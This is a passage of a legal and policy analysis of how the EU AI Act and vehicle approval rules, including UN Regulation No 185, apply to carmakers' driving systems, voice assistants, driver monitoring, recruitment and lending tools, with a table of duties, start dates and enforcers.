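The largest gap concerns training data. Article 10 of the AI Act requires data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, and the provider must look for gaps and for biases that could endanger people or lead to discrimination. The vehicle rules require the manufacturer to document its data processing "if continuous learning algorithms are implemented". But most of the training of a car's perception system may take place before sale, and the performance and documentation rules set no quality criteria for the data used then. An authority could ask about these data when auditing the manufacturer's safety management system, or use its general access to algorithms, but it would have no specific standard to apply.

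Test scenarios partly make up for this. The driving system must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h while the car travels at up to 60 km/h. If the pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle, the car must reduce its impact speed by at least 20 km/h. A badly trained system would probably fail such tests if the test dummies resembled the people it recognises poorly.

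The choice of dummy therefore matters a great deal. Many tests in the valet parking rules use the "smallest relevant object", which the manufacturer specifies as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect. This comes close to letting the manufacturer set the difficulty of its own tests, although the approval authority sets the pass criteria and can demand extra scenarios, and the general rules call for special attention to children and prams.

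**Logging.** The system must record events such as emergency manoeuvres, collisions, failures and requests to a remote operator, with the time, location and software version. The data must survive a serious crash and resist tampering. The rules recommend enough storage for about six months of use. These records should be enough to help identify risks and support monitoring after sale, as Article 12 requires.

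The vehicle rules partly match the AI Act's human oversight requirement in Article 14. Passengers must be able to ask the vehicle to stop safely. Where the safety concept includes a remote operator, passengers must be able to call the operator, who needs camera views inside and outside the vehicle. But the manufacturer can design a system that nobody watches continuously. Article 14 leaves some room for this because it requires oversight to suit the context, so the difference is probably a sensible adaptation.

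**Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.** The vehicle rules cover driving performance, sensor faults and bad weather well, and they apply UN Regulations No 155 and No 156 on cybersecurity and software updates. Article 15 also lists attacks specific to AI, such as corrupting the training data or altering an image so that a model misreads it. The driverless vehicle rules refer to cybersecurity threats only in general terms. A manufacturer that analyses threats properly ought to consider an altered stop sign, but an explicit rule would make such attacks harder to overlook.

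Vehicle law does include some protection for fundamental rights. If the system cannot avoid endangering someone's life, it must not weigh people by personal characristics or put those inside the car ahead of those outside. These rules cover deliberate choices between people the car has already detected, but not cases where the car detects someone late because the training data included few people like them. Late detection seems the more likely way for a driverless car to discriminate.

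### UN Regulation No 185

WP.29 adopted a new regulation on automated driving systems in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes its common safety requirements and the shared method for checking them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the regulation is now numbered 185 and applies to cars, buses, vans, lorries and some light four-wheelers.

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) says the rules rely on a safety management system and a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. A neural network that recognises pedestrians is part of the driving system, so the manufacturer's safety case should have to cover it. However, this is a general safety duty, not a rule on how to select training data.

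The drafting did touch on AI directly. In December 2025, the car industry groups CLEPA and OICA submitted *ADS* (2025), a paper on clarifying the statement about AI in a parallel draft, the global technical regulation on automated driving. A separate UN group is doing more detailed work on AI. According to GlobalAutoRegs, that group was still discussing definitions, use cases and how to manage risks in April 2026.

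Regulation No 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July and will treat the regulation as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, so it cannot be adopted before the end of January 2027. Even then, carmakers will not have to use it for EU approval until the EU makes it compulsory. It will probably shape EU rules anyway, since the European Commission acknowledges that such texts can "decisively influence the content of EU legislation".

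The Netherlands has proposed something closer to the AI Act. Its proposal, set out in a paper of 22 October 2026 that GlobalAutoRegs has summarised, would require an AI management system covering data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring in use. Authorities would examine the company's processes and would not need to repeat the approval for every model update. Such an audit could show whether a manufacturer looked for gaps in its data, but not whether the finished car reliably detects wheelchair users, so driving tests would still be needed. If WP.29 adopted the idea and the EU made it compulsory, rules on training data could apply to European cars through the UN without the Commission using the powers named in the AI Act.

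## Which AI Act duties still reach carmakers

Carmakers have almost no duties under the AI Act for the software that steers and brakes their cars, but they do have duties for their voice assistants, recruitment tools and lending decisions, and for the driver-monitoring products they sell to haulage firms. Some of these duties already apply, and the most demanding begin on 2 December 2027.

Under Article 2(2), the high-risk obligations that start on 2 August 2028 do not apply to vehicles. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* correctly ties that date to products under Section A, but ERTICO, a public-private partnership for intelligent transport, includes vehicle safety components in its list of products covered from that date.

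### What is left for excluded systems

Articles 110 to 112 change little for a system such as lane keeping. Article 110 adds the AI Act to the EU laws that consumer organisations can enforce through collective lawsuits, but hardly any of the Act's duties apply to a carmaker selling lane keeping. For the same reason, the transitional rules in Article 111 have little to postpone. Article 112 requires the Commission to review the Act, including a yearly review of the banned practices and the Annex III uses, and imposes no duties on manufacturers.

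Sandboxes could be more useful, but Articles 57 to 59 apply to excluded systems only "in so far as" vehicle law has integrated the high-risk requirements. This wording suggests that carmakers could gain access gradually. If the Commission wrote a training-data rule for driverless vehicles, a carmaker could perhaps use a sandbox to test compliance with that rule, even if vehicle law still lacked equivalents of the other requirements. Each Member State must have a sandbox running by 2 August 2027, which may well be before vehicle law meets the condition. Until it does, carmakers also cannot use Article 59, which lets companies in a sandbox reuse personal data for certain public-interest projects, including transport safety.

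Article 60a does not depend on changes to vehicle law. It has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*, and lets a Member State allow road tests as follows:

1. The Member State adopts a testing framework, alone or with others, and notifies the Commission before putting it into effect. It does not need the Commission's approval.
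2. The company agrees a test plan with the competent national authority.
3. The company follows most of the conditions in Article 60, the equivalent provision for other high-risk AI. Tests can last six months, with one possible extension of six months. Participants must give informed consent, qualified people must oversee the test, and the company must report serious incidents.
4. The authorities responsible for vehicles and roads cooperate and remove practical obstacles.

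Article 60a leaves out the condition that people must be able to reverse or disregard the AI's decisions. This makes sense for cars, since nobody can reverse an emergency stop. The consent rule fits road tests less well, because a safety driver can agree to take part but a passing cyclist cannot. The Act defines a test subject as somebody who participates, so bystanders depend on the framework's general duty to ensure a high level of protection.

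The tests must also check conformity with Articles 8 to 15, which do not bind carmakers. A company could probably meet this requirement by describing its test as a check of accuracy or robustness. It may not need Article 60a, because recital 26 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) leaves other EU and national law on real-world testing in place. It is less clear how far a framework can depart from vehicle law, because tests must comply with that law, yet its requirements must not stand in the way of Article 60a "to the extent necessary to enable the testing".

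### Whether "only" switches off the prohibitions

Under Article 2(2), "only" the listed provisions apply to excluded systems. The list omits Article 5, which bans certain AI practices, and Article 50, which sets transparency duties. On a literal reading, neither article applies to lane keeping or any other excluded system.

The European Commission's draft guidelines, which use the 2024 list, repeat the word "only" and don't say that the prohibitions still apply. Recital 42 of the Omnibus supports the same reading, because it says the Act's application to machinery, now also in Section B, should be limited to the provisions named in Article 2(2). The testing rules support it too, since Article 60a borrows much of Article 60 but omits the paragraph that expressly preserves the prohibitions in Article 5.

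There is a reasonable case for the opposite reading. The list in Article 2(2) cannot be complete, because it omits Article 3, and nobody can identify a safety component without the definitions there. It also omits Article 76, although the Future of Life Institute's text shows that legislators amended that article specifically to let authorities supervise tests under Article 60a. If some unlisted provisions apply, Article 5 might too. Article 111(2), which is on the list, opens "without prejudice to" Article 5, and recital 27 describes Section B systems as outside the Act only "for most purposes".

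The arguments from Articles 60a and 111(2) are weaker than they look. Article 60a needs definitions and supervisors to work properly, but it does not need Article 5. Article 111(2) covers high-risk systems generally, and it preserves whatever effect Article 5 already has without extending Article 5 to new systems.

The literal reading is therefore stronger, and for Article 50 it is probably right. A court might resist it for Article 5, because it would make a practice banned in a toy lawful in a car's safety system. The Commission's draft does not discuss the conflict. A manufacturer would be unwise to rely on the literal reading, because the fines for banned practices are large and a safety system rarely needs to do anything Article 5 prohibits.

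### Voice assistants

An ordinary voice assistant falls outside the exclusion, so Article 50 clearly applies to it. Since 2 August 2026, a provider has had to make sure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The carmaker is the provider if it sells the assistant under its own name, even if it bought the underlying language model from somebody else.

The European Commission published its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) on 20 July. It said in its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. The Commission now offers the translations on its website and describes the guidelines there as adopted. They are not binding, but Stephenson Harwood expects them to shape enforcement, according to its *EU AI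 Act Update*. The firm also reports that the guidelines use voice assistants as an example.

Drivers could mistake a car's voice assistant for a person, because some cars also connect them to human operators and synthetic voices can now sound human, though a driver who asks the dashboard for the nearest charger probably knows that no human is answering. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*, which covers the earlier draft of the guidelines, warns that calling the product an "assistant" or putting a notice in its documentation is not enough. A short spoken or on-screen message saying that the assistant is an AI would be safer. In a rental car, it would need to be repeated for each new customer.

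Article 50(2) also requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them. Its wording seems to cover an assistant that generates spoken answers. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, notes that the extra time did not apply to the other transparency duties.

An assistant that can create pictures is also subject to two prohibitions that took effect on 2 December 2026. One covers AI that generates sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material. A carmaker can break the law without intending such use if people could foreseeably and repeatedly produce these images and the system lacks reasonable safeguards.

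### Monitoring a driver for fatigue and for mood

A haulage company that fits a camera to watch a lorry driver's eyelids and sound an alarm when the driver grows drowsy is not using emotion recognition. Recital 18 of the AI Act treats fatigue as a physical state and mentions systems that detect tired professional drivers to prevent accidents. Article 5 does not prohibit the camera, and Article 50(3) does not require the company to disclose it. The alarm is a safety component, so the vehicle exclusion would normally cover it.

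Suppose a haulier uses a camera in the lorry cab to judge whether the driver is cheerful or irritable, and passes the result to a manager. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) has banned AI that infers emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The cab is the driver's workplace, and a manager's interest in the driver's attitude is not a safety reason. The haulier breaks the law by using the system, and so does a manufacturer that sells it for this purpose.

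A system that detects anger to prevent aggressive driving is the difficult case, because it infers an emotion but arguably does so for safety. The manufacturer would need evidence that detecting anger prevents accidents, and the haulier would have to keep the results out of staff appraisals. Otherwise almost any employer could present mood monitoring as a safety measure.

Emotion recognition in a private car is legal but heavily regulated. The law firm William Fry describes it as always high-risk under Annex III unless Article 5 bans it. A camera that dims the cabin lights when the driver looks sad would therefore be subject to the full high-risk duties from 2 December 2027, even though it is only a comfort feature.

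Article 50(3) already requires deployers to tell people when emotion recognition is operating, as the European Commission explains in its questions and answers. A taxi company that uses it would have to inform its passengers. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that somebody using AI for a personal, non-professional activity is not a deployer. So there may be nobody who owes this duty in a family car, unless the carmaker runs the system itself, for example as an online service.

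### Recruitment, driver scores and car loans

Annex III lists uses that are high-risk in any industry. From 2 December 2027, a provider must meet the high-risk requirements, run a quality management system, assess the AI system before selling it and usually register it in an EU database. A deployer has lighter duties, such as following the instructions, assigning competent people to oversee the system and keeping its logs.

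**Recruitment.** A carmaker that buys software to rank job applicants is a deployer, while one that builds its own is the provider. A company can also become the provider by accident if it changes an AI system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk, as the European Commission warns in its draft. A carmaker whose personnel department turns a general office chatbot into a CV-ranking tool could therefore take on the provider's duties. The original supplier must then help with documents and technical access, unless it clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

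Annex III covers AI that evaluates workers' performance or allocates tasks based on their behaviour, whether carmakers sell it or use it on their own staff. A lorry maker that offers hauliers an AI service ranking drivers by their braking and speeding is probably the provider of a high-risk system. Software that plans routes from traffic and delivery times alone probably isn't covered.

The lorry maker could not avoid these duties by having a manager approve every score, because the European Commission writes that human involvement does not affect whether a use falls under Annex III. An exemption covers minor tasks, such as narrow procedural ones, but it excludes systems that profile people, and scoring individual drivers almost certainly counts as profiling.

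AI that assesses the creditworthiness of private individuals is also high-risk, so the duties apply to a carmaker's finance arm when it uses such a system to decide on car loans. It must assess the effect on customers' fundamental rights before using the system, though since July 2026 it can reuse parts of its data protection assessment. Under the Commission's draft, a system that looks only at a company's accounts is not high-risk, even if the company wants to lease 200 vans, and checking an owner who backs the company's loan does not change this.

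**Biometric uses.** Annex III leaves out systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be, so unlocking a car with the owner's face should not be high-risk. Using a car's outside cameras to identify passers-by remotely would be high-risk where the law allows it.

If one unit of a high-risk system is lawfully on the market before 2 December 2027, the provider can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. A driver-scoring product launched in November 2027 could stay outside the high-risk rules for years, though this may be hard to sustain because software companies often change their products.

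### Systems that are high-risk under both rules

Some systems fall under both Article 6(1) and Annex III. For example, a single AI system might warn a drowsy lorry driver and also give the employer a weekly score of the driver's performance. The exclusion covers the system as a safety component, but scoring workers is an Annex III use.

A literal reading of Article 2(2) removes the Annex III duties here too, as it does for a distraction camera that also infers emotions. The counterargument is that the exclusion removes only the duties that follow from Article 6(1). Vehicle law covers whether the warning works, but not whether a low score is a fair reason to dismiss somebody. The literal reading would also let a supplier avoid the Annex III duties by adding a safety function to its workplace surveillance software.

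The new Article 43(3) has a rule for overlaps with Section A laws, but it offers little guidance for vehicles. The high-risk requirements apply to Section A products however the overlap is resolved, while for a vehicle that resolution determines whether they apply at all.

In practice, many products that both warn drivers and score them for employers should count as two AI systems. Compulsory drowsiness and distraction warning systems are not allowed to keep or share their data, so an employer's weekly score needs a separate data flow. The scoring software then naturally counts as a system with its own purpose, and Annex III would apply to it. The literal reading remains a problem where one model performs both functions and nobody can sensibly separate them.

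### Staff training and general-purpose models

Article 4 has applied since 2 February 2025 and concerns AI literacy, the knowledge staff need to work with AI sensibly. It originally required companies to do their best to ensure a sufficient level. Since 27 July 2026 they need only "take measures to support" its development, and do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 4 is missing from the list in Article 2(2), so it may not cover engineers who work only on excluded systems. That would make little difference to a carmaker, which will almost certainly have other employees who use AI.

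The duties for general-purpose models, such as large language models, have applied since 2 August 2025. The model's provider must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A carmaker that merely connects such a model to its voice assistant provides an AI system, not the model.

In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested that a carmaker that retrains another company's AI model becomes the provider of the modified model if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Suppose a carmaker takes a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), and retrains it on 100 million tokens of in-car conversations. By the usual rule of thumb, the original training took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations and the retraining about 4 ×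 10¹⁹, so the carmaker would need to do roughly 50,000 times as much retraining to reach the threshold. Ordinary adaptation is therefore very unlikely to make a carmaker a model provider, though training a large language model from scratch could.

The vehicle exclusion does not cover general-purpose AI models, because Article 2(2) refers to AI systems, not models. If a company places such a model on the market and a carmaker builds it into driving software, the model's provider keeps its duties under the Act even though the driving software is exempt.

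### Radio equipment in cars

Radio equipment is in Section A, and modern cars contain a lot of it, including mobile data connections, keyless entry and radar. If AI in one of these units were high-risk under radio law, the full requirements would apply to it from 2 August 2028, despite the exclusion for the car.

The new Article 6(1c) makes it unlikely that EU radio law would make a car's AI high-risk. The Commission's draft guidelines note that radio law lets manufacturers check health and safety risks themselves, even if they don't follow harmonised standards. Outside assessment may become compulsory for other reasons, such as efficient use of radio spectrum, but those reasons don't count under Article 6(1c). AI that interprets radar signals for emergency braking should therefore be high-risk only through vehicle law, and the exclusion should cover it.

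Radio law also allows rules on access to emergency services, and these could be treated differently. If the EU required outside assessment of a device under such rules, the reason would arguably be people's health and safety, so Article 6(1c) might not help carmakers.

### Enforcement and fines

National market surveillance authorities enforce most of these duties, but the national financial supervisor normally does so for AI that a licensed lender uses in its lending. For road tests under Article 60a, the responsible body is the competent national authority or the relevant authority under vehicle law.

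The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Article 75(1) also gives it exclusive power over AI systems when the same company or group develops both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. The article makes an exception for AI systems "related to products" under any Annex I law, and Annex I includes the vehicle laws. The exception doesn't require the system to be high-risk, so it should cover a voice assistant built into a car, even if the carmaker's group trained the language model.

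Legislators explained in recital 31 that national authorities should keep responsibility where specific sectoral supervision exists. That reason is more convincing for brakes than for a chatbot, which type-approval hardly examines. The arrangement also divides the work awkwardly, because the AI Office would supervise the group's model while a national authority supervised the assistant that uses it. The AI Office might also supervise a chatbot on the carmaker's website that uses the same model, because that chatbot is less closely connected to the vehicle.

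The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*). It is €15 million or 3% for breaches of Article 50 and most high-risk duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false information. For large companies, the higher of the two amounts applies. The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3%. The Act sets no specific fine for breaching Article 4, so Member States decide the penalty.

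A carmaker with €100 billion in turnover could be fined up to €7 billion under the AI Act for selling a system that infers lorry drivers' moods for their managers. Under vehicle law, the Commission can fine it at most €300 million for a defect in 10,000 cars. Fines near the AI Act limit are unlikely because authorities must keep them proportionate.

| Duty | Example | Start date | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
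| Ban on inferring emotions at work (Article 5) | Mood monitoring of a lorry driver | 2 February 2025 | National market surveillance authority |
| Ban on AI for non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material (Article 5) | Image generator in a car's entertainment system | 2 December 2026 | National market surveillance authority |
| AI literacy (Article 4) | Training for staff who use AI | 2 February 2025, softened 27 July 2026 | National market surveillance authority |
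| General-purpose model duties | Carmaker that trains and markets its own large language model | 2 August 2025 | AI Office |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI (Article 50(1)) | Voice assistant | 2 August 2026 | National market surveillance authority |
| Marking synthetic content (Article 50(2)) | Generated speech or pictures | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems | National market surveillance authority |
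| Announcing emotion recognition (Article 50(3)) | Taxi company that monitors passengers' moods | 2 August 2026 | National market surveillance authority |
| Conditions for road tests (Article 60a) | Automated car tested under a national framework | 2 August 2026, where a Member State allows it | Competent national authority or relevant vehicle authority |
| High-risk duties under Annex III | CV ranking, driver scores | 2 December 2027 | National market surveillance authority |
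| High-risk duties under Annex III | Credit checks for private car loans | 2 December 2027 | National financial supervisor, for licensed lenders |
| High-risk duties for Section A products | Radio unit that needs outside assessment for safety reasons | 2 August 2028 | National authority for radio equipment |
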